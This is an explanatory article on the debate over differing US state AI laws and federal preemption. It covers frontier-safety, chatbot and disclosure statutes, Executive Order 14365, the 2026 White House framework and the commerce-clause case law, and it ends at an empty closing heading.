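# The patchwork objection to state AI laws and the efforts to align those laws

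## State AI laws and the federal attempts to displace them

The United States has no general federal statute on artificial intelligence. Congress has debated several and passed none, so most of the AI-specific rules that bind a company there come from the states. AI companies and their trade groups object less to any single state law than to the sum. Their complaint, the patchwork objection, is that differing state AI laws together impose a burden out of proportion to what any one of them achieves. They want Congress to put one national standard in place of the state ones. State legislators have answered partly by defending the differences and partly by removing them, through what lawyers call harmonization or the alignment of laws: deliberate action by states to make their laws the same or compatible. (The phrase has nothing to do with "AI alignment", the effort to make AI systems behave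 as people intend.)

### What the states regulate

Most of the dispute concerns four kinds of law, which bind different companies.

Duties on frontier developers apply to the fewest companies. In these laws, a frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, usually with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, usually those with revenue above $500 million a year. The leading example is California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to draft and share safety reports, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a review by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

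Consequential-decision laws cover AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Colorado passed the broadest of them in 2024. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment study, note that the act set requirements for developers as well as the businesses using their systems, and that these requirements applied before a system had made any decisions. Colorado replaced the act with a narrower one in May 2026, before the original took effect. Connecticut's rules on automated employment decisions have been in force since October 2026, according to the National Law Review's survey of the year's state laws.

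Chatbot and child-safety rules apply to the operators of chatbots, especially companion chatbots, which people use for company and conversation. California and New York passed the first two such laws in 2025. Operators must warn users that the chatbot is not human and address risks such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Fourteen states passed companion-chatbot or similar laws in the first half of 2026, eight under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control (Brennen 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, New York University's Center on Technology Policy). The parties differ on details, with Republican-backed bills more often including strong age verification and parental oversight.

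Disclosure and labeling rules are meant to let people know when content is machine-made. Utah's Digital Content Provenance Standards Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers and platforms to disclose this through both data embedded in the file and marks that viewers can see. Washington's version takes effect a month later.

A company the size of OpenAI or Google can be subject to all four kinds of law. A startup that sells software for screening job applicants may be subject to only one kind, but in every state that has passed such a law.

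### Counting bills and laws

Counts of state AI laws vary by source. MultiState tracks anything related to AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for tech companies, made its own count as part of an argument for preemption, which Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes. *The State of State AI* (2025), from the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, has a far lower figure because it includes only bills that could affect how private companies develop or deploy AI. The count of bills for 2026 comes from *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, an advocacy group for startups.

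| Period | Counted by | Bills introduced | Laws enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | MultiState | 634 | 99 |
| 2025 | MultiState | 1,208 | 144 |
| 2025 | CCIA | 1,134 | 131 |
| 2025 | Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | 20 |
| 2025 | Brennen | not given | 159 |
| 2026 session | Engine | more than 1,500 | not given |
| 2026, to July 1 | Brennen | not given | 109 |

By MultiState's figures, about one bill in eight became law in 2025. Some of the rest ran out of time. Most legislatures work in two-year sessions, and MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* lists 21 states where bills left unfinished at the end of 2025 lapsed. Sponsors who still want those bills must file them again, which adds to the next year's total. Many bills also overlap. Legislators introduced more than 100 chatbot bills in 2026, which produced 14 laws. Governors veto other bills, as Gavin Newsom did with California's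 first frontier-safety bill in 2024 and Glenn Youngkin did with Virginia's bill on the Colorado model in 2025.

Even the count of enacted laws overstates how many a company has to obey. Of the 144 laws in MultiState's 2025 tally, 67 deal with deepfakes, mostly by penalizing particular uses of AI. Another 27 contain no mandate (they set up study groups, for instance), and 22 bind only government bodies. The remaining 28 impose specific mandates on private developers or deployers, and most of these are narrow. A trade group that cites a thousand bills and a legislator who cites two dozen laws can both be accurate because they are counting different things.

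The 109 laws of early 2026 came from 29 states. By the same date in 2025, 39 states had passed 121 laws. The July count excludes any laws that legislatures still in session, including California's, passed later in the year. Brennen's center publishes full-year figures only in December.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes a valid federal law override a state law that conflicts with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) describes two kinds. In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that certain state laws must give way. Courts can also infer preemption when a federal scheme leaves no room for state rules, when nobody could obey both laws at once, or when the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. In every case judges ask what Congress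 intended, and they have sometimes started by presuming that it did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety.

How much state law survives depends on whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling.

- **Federal floor:** a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws standing. The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour; a state may require more but not less.
- **Federal ceiling:** a federal standard that bars states from going further. Since 1978 no state has been allowed to make its own rules on airline "rates, routes, or services".

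A third possibility is for Congress to forbid state rules and put nothing in their place, which ChangeLab Solutions' *Fundamentals of Preemption* (2019) calls vacuum preemption. Congress has rarely done this. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that when Congress overrode state law on earlier technologies, it typically supplied a federal rule, and that settling the rule helped it decide which state powers to remove. They also cite a Supreme Court holding that Congress may not forbid states to legislate in a field unless it has a federal scheme that regulates the private parties involved.

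### The ten-year moratorium

The first serious federal attempt would have displaced state AI laws and put almost nothing in their place. In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in that year's budget reconciliation bill. EFF, the digital-rights group, objected that the ban would override existing laws as well as block new ones. In the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, a state senator listed laws that would be overridden, from Colorado's act to the election-deepfake laws of twenty states, and complained that Congress offered no alternative. By June the ban's backers had tied it to federal broadband money, and their last revision tried to exempt state laws on child online safety. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

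As an act of Congress, the ban could have displaced state law directly, which neither the executive order nor the White House framework that followed could do by itself. The Center for American Progress (2025), which opposed the ban, judged that it would have blocked most AI laws in any state it applied to. The ban was legally vulnerable because it set no federal rule of its own. As Fu and Phillips-Robins read the Supreme Court's decisions, a bare prohibition addressed to the states is open to constitutional challenge, although the broadband version, which relied on funding conditions, might have fared better.

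### Executive Order 14365

The push for federal preemption resumed in the autumn of 2025. A draft executive order leaked in November, and MultiState (2025) suspected that the White House wanted to use it as leverage to get preemption into the annual defense bill. That attempt also failed. On December 11, President Trump signed the order as Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its first stated ground is the patchwork objection, that state-by-state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and makes compliance harder, especially for startups.

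Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and told it to make the listed states ineligible for non-deployment money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021. States had meant to spend that money on things other than building networks, and one estimate puts it at more than $21 billion. He also told other agencies to look for grants they could condition in the same way. The order directed the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) toward federal positions that might override state rules.

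A president cannot preempt state law by executive order, and *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) notes that this order does not claim to. The task force can sue states, but only on grounds that the Constitution or a federal statute already provides. The ground most often discussed is the "dormant" commerce clause, the doctrine that the Constitution limits how far a state may burden trade between states even where Congress has not acted. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, thinks this argument is weak against the best-known state AI laws. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that a state law generally survives unless it deliberately favors in-state businesses, which these laws do not. Under an older test, from 1970, a court can strike down a law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefit. This test is close to the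 patchwork objection, but a judge applying it would have to decide that a safety law brings too little safety to justify the burden, and Bullock expects courts to leave that judgment to legislatures. He accepts that the task force could still win against some particular law. No court has tested the argument against the most prominent target, Colorado's act, because the state rewrote it before any court ruled on the lawsuits against it.

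The threat to withhold federal funds was the stronger source of pressure on states. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) argues that the administration cannot change funding terms that Congress set, but a state can spend years finding out whether that is true. Bullock expected the threat to put the most pressure on small, rural, conservative states that need broadband funds, and the least on California and New York, which can afford to go without them.

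The 2026 figures only partly support this. Ten fewer states had passed an AI law by July than a year earlier, which is consistent with a chilling effect. But Brennen found no clear pattern in which states held back. Of the states under full Republican control, 61 percent had passed one, compared with 69 percent of those under full Democratic control, and the states' broadband allocations did not explain the difference. Legislators did shift their attention toward child safety and data centers, which Trump had told his advisers to leave out of the preemption proposal they were to draft for Congress. The administration also applied pressure less formally. In NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, said his transparency bill never came to a vote after the administration sent a one-line memo opposing it.

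Federal regulators moved slowly. On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted to seek comment on a policy statement that existing federal law would impliedly preempt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. A policy statement is an agency's opinion of the law, and the Brennan Center notes that courts no longer have to defer to agencies' interpretations of the statutes they administer.

### The White House framework of March 2026

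The order had also called for a proposal to Congress. The White House released it on March 20, 2026, as the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In about four pages of recommendations, the White House asked Congress to replace "fifty discordant" standards with one that is "minimally burdensome". *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) describes the framework as nonbinding. It outlined legislation the president would like to sign, but it could not affect state laws until Congress enacted it.

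Its aims are more specific than the order's. States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. They could still zone data centers and set rules for their own use of AI. They would lose the power to regulate AI development, which the White House calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", and to penalize a developer for someone else's unlawful use of its model. They also could not "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it.

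Of the four kinds of state law, this would most affect the duties of frontier developers, which are almost by definition rules on development. Whether consequential-decision laws survived would depend on how a court interpreted "unduly." Child-safety rules for chatbots would probably stand. The framework would leave frontier developers with few safety requirements, because the White House proposed little to replace the state rules. It wants national security agencies to understand the most capable models and consult their developers, and it opposes any new federal body with power to make AI rules.

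Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) observes that none of these efforts had become a statute by late November 2026. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, was moving toward a floor.

### The state hedge

Some supporters of state AI laws value them for a reason that has little to do with local needs: keeping AI safety rules in state law means that a change of federal policy does not remove them all. This practice is called the state hedge. The standard example of such a change is in the opening paragraph of Executive Order 14365, where Trump recalls that he revoked his predecessor's AI policy in January 2025. The revocation took only his signature, whereas opponents of SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have to persuade two separate legislatures to remove both laws without Congress or the courts.

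The hedge protects against a president who changes course and a Congress that does nothing, but Congress could end it with a single statute that set a ceiling on state rules. A statute that set only a floor would leave it intact. Not all defenders of state power want states to regulate frontier safety. In November 2026 the National Governors Association asked Congress to preserve state authority over consumers, workers and children but to have the federal government oversee risks of national and international scope, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Catastrophic risk from frontier models would seem to fall under federal oversight in that division.

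The patchwork objection is the main argument against using state laws as a hedge against a federal reversal. The hedge works only if independent legislatures hold the rules, and independent legislatures write different definitions, thresholds and deadlines. The objection therefore applies to the whole arrangement, while other objections, that a law is useless or distorts what models say, apply to individual statutes. People who want strict regulation can also accept it. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas who wants states to keep their power until strong federal legislation exists, told NPR that avoiding a patchwork is "a good rule of thumb". Whether the objection is decisive against the hedge depends on how much the differences cost and how many of them the states can remove without Congress.

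## The industry case that differing state rules are unworkable

A company that sells software online can reach customers in every state on the day it launches. If each state has its own rules, the company has to work out which laws cover its product and what they require, then build either several versions or one that complies with them all. Much of that work goes into reconciling the rules instead of making the product safer. Engine makes this argument for startups, saying that a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations.

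Others make similar complaints but propose somewhat different remedies. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, says the trade group objects to "varying definitions, obligations, and enforcement standards" and wants a consistent national approach. Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, calls the patchwork "a tax on Main Street businesses" and wants federal law to preempt state law, except on insurance regulation. Lee, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, argues in *The Growing Risks of Fragmented State AI Laws* that exempting categories of state law from preemption would only preserve the fragmentation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, prefers an act of Congress to an executive order, which a later president could revoke. The White House, in a statement that CFO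 Dive quotes, said its framework "can succeed only if it is applied uniformly across the United States."

### Six claims within the objection

These documents run together at least six claims, and each needs different evidence.

The simplest objection is that companies must repeat paperwork. This is true if several states want much the same information and no single document will satisfy them all. There is little evidence of this so far for frontier developers. Engine itself describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing a template, so a developer can probably reuse most of what it writes. Cato gives a better example, from laws meant to help companies. Texas and Connecticut have created regulatory sandboxes, programs that relax some rules for companies testing AI products. Unless states recognize one another's approvals, a company that wants this relief nationwide must apply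 to each state separately.

Differing definitions cause trouble when a product meets a legal definition in one state but not in another. Chatbot laws are the clearest case in 2026. Washington's HB 2225 regulates companion chatbots, while Georgia's SB 540, according to Engine, also covers chatbots embedded in other platforms, with no exemption. A company whose tutoring app converses with users has to decide state by state whether it operates a regulated chatbot. It could treat itself as covered everywhere, but it would then take on duties that some states did not intend to impose on it. Lee gives a milder example, in which a business could satisfy both states' rules by always disclosing its use of AI. Maine requires disclosure only where a reasonable consumer might otherwise be misled, while an Illinois bill would have required it more widely.

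A company often doesn't have to redo its work for each state's deadlines and thresholds, which makes the differences less of a burden. When laws differ only in how early they apply or how much they require, obeying the strictest one satisfies the rest. Utah's labeling law takes effect a month before Washington's, so a developer that is ready for Utah will also be ready for Washington, provided both states accept the same technical marks. Illinois will require outside audits of the largest frontier developers from 2028. California and New York do not require these audits, but a developer that commissions one for Illinois breaks no rule in either state.

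The most serious problem would be state laws that contradict each other. Bradley, also of the Chamber, writes of "a maze of contradictory requirements", and Lee of conflicting audit rules. Two state laws contradict each other only if one requires what the other forbids and a company cannot treat customers in the two states differently. An online service can usually tell roughly where a user is and change its warnings or features to match. But a company cannot vary a model's training by state, because the model is trained once for everybody. This makes Tennessee's SB 1493 important. Engine reports that it makes knowingly training AI to provide emotional support a Class A felony. Washington, meanwhile, requires companion chatbots to respond to users who express thoughts of self-harm. The two laws nearly conflict, but a fixed message referring the user to a crisis line would seem to satisfy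 Washington without any training that Tennessee prohibits. Lee's own examples of conflict are differences in scope, and a company can obey both laws in each pair at some extra cost.

The claim of constant change has stronger support, because Colorado revised its rules faster than companies could prepare for them. Its legislature passed the consequential-decision law in May 2024, with duties due to begin on February 1, 2026. It then postponed them to June 30, and on May 14 the governor signed a replacement, SB 189, that starts in January 2027. The original law required impact assessments and risk management programs, while the replacement focuses mainly on notice and disclosure. A business that had prepared on time for the original law did a good deal of work that the replacement made unnecessary. This example does less to support a federal law, however, because industry had pressed for the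 changes and federal AI policy has also been unstable, as the January 2025 revocation showed.

Finally, critics object that one state can in effect govern the whole country. A company that finds separate versions too expensive may apply the strictest state's rule everywhere or, as Cato fears, withhold a product nationwide to avoid breaking one state's law. States also copy each other's rules. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a research group skeptical of regulation, complains that officials in New York, New Jersey and Maryland openly celebrate adopting California's standards. The critics' description is fair for frontier developers. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and, according to Engine, called the pattern a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set the standard that the rest of the market follows.

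This last claim is in tension with the others. If California's rule prevails everywhere, a company faces one rule, and the complaint is that voters in Texas had no say in it. That is a serious complaint about democracy, but it is nearly the opposite of a complaint about fifty different regimes. An industry group can make both complaints only if it says which kind of law each applies to. Dean Ball's essay *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (Hyperdimensional, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes. Sometimes states converge on a common text. Sometimes they settle on a few frameworks and the strictest becomes the national standard, as he thinks has happened with data privacy. Occasionally they produce a true patchwork, which Ball in January 2026 thought "perhaps even likely" for AI. By the end of the legislative season, he looked right about chatbots but wrong, at least for the moment, about frontier safety.

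### Age verification and data limits

At a panel in Washington on December 1, 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that some laws require online services to verify their users' ages while restricting the collection or retention of the personal information that verification depends on. This sounds like a true contradiction. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Schruers used the example to show how complicated the rules have become for companies operating nationwide.

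Missouri's law on pornography sites is a fair test because it contains both duties. According to Biometric Update's *US age assurance enters implementation phase as courts, lawmakers refine rules*, a site must check ages through a third-party service that uses a government ID, a digital ID or records of personal transactions. A site that fails to comply owes $10,000 a day. It also owes $10,000 for each instance of improperly retained user data, and up to $250,000 if a minor gets in.

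A site can obey all of this because Missouri restricts keeping the data, and an age check needs the data only briefly. The third party examines the ID, tells the site that the visitor is over 18, and deletes the document, and the site keeps only that answer.

A ban on collecting the data would be harder to reconcile with a duty to check it. Even so, a service could follow a ban on ID checks in one state and a requirement for them in another, because the two rules would apply to different users. The main difficulty is that the company needs more than one system. For example, from January 1, 2027, California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems to ask for a date of birth when someone sets up an account, then pass an age bracket to sites and apps. A birth date typed in by the user does not meet Missouri's ID check requirement, so a site subject to both laws cannot rely on California's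 method alone. Companies also could not adopt the California signal as a general-purpose tool, since AB 1856, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2026, prohibits requesting it unless a law requires the request.

So a company can obey both sets of rules, but at a cost and with some legal risk. It has to judge when retention becomes "improper", and it may later have to prove that it checked a user whose documents it has deleted.

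Schruers also warned that services might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. Some have, including Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, which blocks the site in 25 states instead of checking ages there. But Aylo is a large company, and it is avoiding the age check itself. A national mandate would impose the same check in all fifty states, leaving Aylo no state where it could operate without one.

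National legislation would not remove the tension between protecting privacy and verifying age either. The White House framework asks Congress for both privacy protections and age-verification requirements, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Reed Smith's *Decoding the 2026 White House AI Blueprint* likewise lists limits on data collection beside age assurance. A single federal law could at least settle the trade-off once and name an acceptable method. That would help companies, though less than the word "contradiction" suggests.

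### Small firms

Trade groups say that small firms suffer most, and their economic reasoning is sound. Having a lawyer read a new statute costs a company of ten people about as much as a company of ten thousand, but the larger company spreads the cost over far more revenue. A letter published by U.S. Black Chambers (2025) adds that small businesses have the most to lose from avoiding AI, because it can help them compete with better-resourced rivals.

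The Chamber supports the argument with surveys. CIO Dive reports one in which 65 percent of small-business owners worried about compliance and litigation costs from differing state laws on privacy, AI and technology, 14 points more than in 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) also cites a finding that a quarter of owners do not use AI tools because of legal or compliance concerns. Both figures measure worry, and neither isolates worry about differing state AI laws. The first also covers privacy laws, and the second may include concerns about other legal issues, such as copyright.

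Defenders of the frontier laws reply that the revenue and computing thresholds exempt small firms by design. No ordinary startup comes near either one. Engine answers that a standard built around the largest models still affects the startups that build on them, but it does not explain how. A developer might pass on its costs or tighten its terms of use, but a published safety framework costs little compared with training such a model, so the effect on a startup's bill should be slight.

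The small-firm argument has to rest on the other kinds of law, where it is stronger. Oregon's SB 1546 lets individuals sue chatbot companies, which matters more to a startup with one lawyer than to Google. Tennessee's SB 1493 adds a private right to sue with $150,000 in damages. These burdens come partly from how strict the laws are, but a startup that enters several such states also has to learn a different liability rule in each.

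The argument fits some small firms much better than others. Nearly 60 percent of small businesses use generative AI, according to Richards's letter. Most of them are customers of AI companies, and a restaurant that drafts its menus with a chatbot has few duties under any of these laws. A local business also deals mainly with its own state's rules. The patchwork is a real problem for Engine's typical member, a small company that sells a regulated product nationally.

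States can also write exemptions without help from Congress, but they do not always do so. A 2025 Colorado bill to narrow the state's original law would have exempted small businesses, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork*, but it failed in committee. Exempting small businesses also has a drawback, because a chatbot that harms a child does the same harm whatever its operator's revenue.

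### The dormant commerce clause after *Ross*

The objection also has a constitutional form. Executive Order 14365 asserts that state laws sometimes "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". The claim relies on the dormant commerce clause, and the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) now governs it.

The case concerned California's Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork from pigs confined so tightly that they cannot turn around. California imports almost all its pork, so producers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. The producers conceded that the law did not favor Californian farmers over outsiders, but argued that a state may almost never pass a law whose practical effect is to control commerce outside its borders. All nine justices rejected such a rule. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that nearly every state law has effects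 beyond the state, and that the older cases the producers cited were about protectionism.

The broadest form of the "one state governs all" claim therefore no longer works in court. A company cannot win merely by showing that California's rule changes what it does in Ohio.

The producers' other argument relied on the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which weighs a law's burden on commerce against its local benefits. The justices split in an unusual way on this argument.

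| Justices | Did the producers plausibly allege a substantial burden? | Could a court weigh it against this law's benefits? | Outcome favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Uphold dismissal |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes | Uphold dismissal |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Uphold dismissal |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Return to lower court |

Five justices saw a substantial burden on interstate commerce, and six thought courts could weigh such a burden against a law's benefits. Only four held both views, so the producers lost their challenge to the state animal welfare law. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) concludes that the *Pike* balancing test survives, but that the majority tied it so closely to discrimination that challengers may now have to allege discrimination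 against interstate commerce. That is a problem for opponents of the main state AI laws, which do not discriminate, as Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* also finds.

An AI company could still argue that state rules burden it more than Proposition 12 burdened pork producers. Four of the justices who upheld that law reasoned that producers could change all their operations, separate the pork meant for California, or leave that market. A chatbot operator has the same choices, since it can show a warning to users in one state only. But a developer facing a state rule on training would have to train a second model, which costs far more than separating pork. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* also argues that *Ross* need not control the outcome for AI, because AI involves interstate commerce and speech much more than earlier products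 did. However, SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require developers to write, publish and report things, not to build a different model for each state, so a judge would have trouble finding that they impose a heavier burden than rebuilding barns.

The Court also left open how to treat conflicting requirements that two or more states impose on the same business, which is closer to the patchwork objection. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have historically judged such conflicts under a different framework from the one they use for a single state's law. *Ross* therefore does not foreclose a claim based on a real conflict between two AI statutes. A company bringing that claim would have to show that the statutes contradict each other outright, which trade groups have so far asserted more often than they have demonstrated.

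Some critics of state regulation have largely accepted that courts will not use the dormant commerce clause to strike down the laws they oppose. The International Center for Law & Economics calls *Ross* part of a "significant retreat" by the judiciary. Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* acknowledges that the decision narrowed the doctrine and proposes instead a test of whether a state law undermines the conditions for a functioning union. No court has to adopt that test. The surer route, which the *Ross* majority itself described, is for Congress to use its power over interstate commerce to displace the state laws.

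### What uniformity leaves undecided

Even if all six claims were true, and companies did face repeated paperwork, clashing definitions, rules that keep changing and some laws that cannot be obeyed together, the case for a single set of rules would not by itself mean that those rules should be light. If Congress enacted SB 53 word for word as national law, or something much stricter, it would end the patchwork in frontier safety as completely as the White House's proposal would.

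Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued in reply to Schruers on the December panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections in federal law. A company that objected to his plan would have to say what was wrong with the protections, because it could no longer complain of inconsistency.

The industry documents often combine two complaints, that state rules differ and that they are too burdensome, without distinguishing them. Richards's main example against the patchwork is Colorado's original act, which he objects to because it could make businesses liable for discriminatory results without proof of intent. That objection would apply equally to a single federal statute with the same rule. The White House asks for a standard that is both national and "minimally burdensome", but the patchwork objection supports only the request for a national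 standard. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) goes further and asks Congress to suspend certain state laws while it develops a framework, which would make the rules temporarily uniform by leaving no rules in those areas.

A preference for lighter rules may well be right, but it needs a separate argument about harms and benefits. The trade groups don't always insist on lighter rules, either. TechInformed's *Fragmented AI and privacy rules may slow small business AI adoption* reports that the Chamber supports a federal privacy bill that would override state laws while giving consumers rights to see, correct and delete their data. Schruers told the panel that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not". If that is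 his view, he could accept a demanding federal statute, or even a common text that the states adopted.

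## The case for letting states differ

State legislators of both parties, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), and some scholars of federalism make two arguments for letting states keep writing their own AI laws. The first is that the differences between those laws are worth the cost, and the second is that Congress is offering something worse. Supporters can make either argument while accepting that differing laws cost companies money.

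### States as laboratories

The idea of states as "laboratories of democracy" goes back to Justice Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a state certificate to manufacture ice for sale. Brandeis did not claim that controls of this kind would cure the Depression, and he called the objections to them "obvious and grave". But he argued that nobody could know without trying, and that a single state could "serve as a laboratory" and experiment "without risk to the rest of the country".

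According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann*, the Court never overruled the majority's decision, but later rulings that recognized broad legislative power have effectively superseded it. Brandeis was telling judges to leave state experiments alone. He wanted both the nation and the states to be free to experiment, so his dissent gives states no legal protection against Congress. In the AI debate, the dissent serves as a policy argument.

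Letting states differ suits AI policy well because nobody knows which rules work. Rubenstein points out in *Federalism & Algorithms* that states can run their trials at the same time, so legislators learn faster than they would if Congress tried one rule after another. Weinberg agrees in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that "parallel beats serial". Rubenstein thinks even failed bills are useful. Because California's first frontier-safety bill, SB 1047, stood a real chance of becoming law, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had to show which rules they would fight.

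Some laws have spread in the way the argument predicts. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*, which makes the conservative case for state power, cites a 2025 Maryland law that prohibits denying someone health care solely on the basis of an AI recommendation. At least six states have similar laws. State-by-state lawmaking also limited the spread of Colorado's 2024 act, which many people thought was a mistake. Texas cut a similar bill down before passing it, Virginia's governor vetoed another, and Colorado replaced the act.

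Neither example gives legislators much evidence about results. A law can spread because it is popular, whether or not it works. Colorado's act never took effect, so we don't know whether it would have reduced discrimination. The states are also less independent than the metaphor implies. Rubenstein observes that national interest groups promote the same policies wherever they have political influence.

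In *Debunking Myths About AI Laws and the Proposed Moratorium* (2025), Williams of EPIC and Winters of the Consumer Federation of America praise states for trying varied approaches. They also reassure companies that they won't need a separate compliance system for each state, because most bills on automated decisions copy Colorado's. Both points can be partly true, but the more closely states copy one another, the less they can learn from comparing results.

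### Experiments that reach other states

Critics reply that Brandeis endorsed state experiments only if they posed no risk to the rest of the country, and that AI laws often fail this condition. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, makes this case in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025). He argues that because training is "not a modular process", a New York rule about it also changes the model used by people in Ohio, who can't vote in New York. The Civitas Institute likewise objects to states pulling "unwilling residents" of other states into their experiments. Frazier would rather have companies experiment, with help from regulatory sandboxes. He admits that the constitutional law on this is unsettled, and after *Ross* his argument is stronger as policy than as law.

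He is right about rules that dictate how a developer trains a model. Fu and Phillips-Robins, who are more sympathetic to the states, agree that model development is a national market. They expect it to benefit from uniform rules because developers have high upfront costs and sell much the same product everywhere. Spillover also keeps states from testing different rules, because if a developer changes its model for everybody to satisfy California, no state is left with the old model for comparison. Rubenstein concedes that where the strictest state sets the standard for all, the states begin to look like "a single lab with multiple locations".

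The reply is weaker against the frontier laws that states have passed. Frazier was writing about an early version of the RAISE Act, which would have barred releases that posed an "unreasonable" risk. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and report. Ohioans can read a safety framework published for California, but its publication does not change the model they use. If a developer has to follow its own framework, the commitments in it do extend to every state, but the developer chose those commitments itself.

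The effects of rules on how people use AI mostly stay within the state. Lawfare gives the example of a school district's rules on when teachers may use AI, which have no chance of changing how a lab builds its models, and calls such rules "ripe for robust experimentation". An employer can give job applicants in Connecticut a notice that it does not give in Georgia. Most state activity concerns how AI is used. *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, which is generally skeptical of state regulation, finds that most of this activity does not regulate how AI systems are built.

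Some products are harder to classify. Frazier's example is AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel. An agent planning one trip may deal with businesses in several states, and each state could have its own rule on when the agent must disclose that it is a machine. On the whole, though, the laboratories argument is strong for state laws on the use of AI and weak for state laws on training.

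### Industries that already live with differing laws

National companies have always had to follow different laws in different places. Boondoggle's *Beware Corporations Whining About a 'Patchwork of State Laws'* lists taxes, labor rules, consumer protection and licensing among the areas where this happens. Insurance is an extreme case. Since 1945 a federal statute has left its regulation mainly to the states, so a national insurer answers to a regulator in each one. Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce would leave insurance to the states. Every state also has its own data breach law, so a company that loses customers' records has to work out whom to notify in each state and how soon.

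Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, sees "no evidence" that AI companies cannot comply with the existing laws. Butler, who runs EPIC, is an advocate, but the burden of proof seems to fall on companies that call compliance impossible. Weinberg adds that the state laws that apply to smaller AI companies mostly require transparency and consumer notices, which states already require in other regulated industries.

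Data breach notification is the closest comparison. A breach notice resembles a safety incident report, which a frontier developer must send to a state authority when a model has caused or nearly caused serious harm. A company can send different versions of either document to different states without changing its product. Insurance is a looser fit, because insurers already tailor policies and prices to each state. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that local rules work best in markets that vary from place to place. That description fits mortgage lending with AI much better than it fits the underlying model. The R Street Institute rejects such comparisons, saying that regulating AI piecemeal is nothing like regulating "pencils and pork bellies".

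Some industries have found differences between state laws intolerable. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe how carmakers fought California's emissions limits in the 1960s, then asked for national standards once New York and Pennsylvania considered limits too. In 1967 Congress overrode state emissions rules and let only California seek a waiver. Carmakers could accept two standards, but not more. Food manufacturers asked for preemption in the late 1980s, when many states were considering bills on nutrition labels. They got it in exchange for tough federal rules, which states could enforce but not change.

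So a national business can survive a good deal of variation in state rules. Weinberg accepts that complying in every state has real costs, but he considers them trivial for the big AI companies.

### The federal alternative

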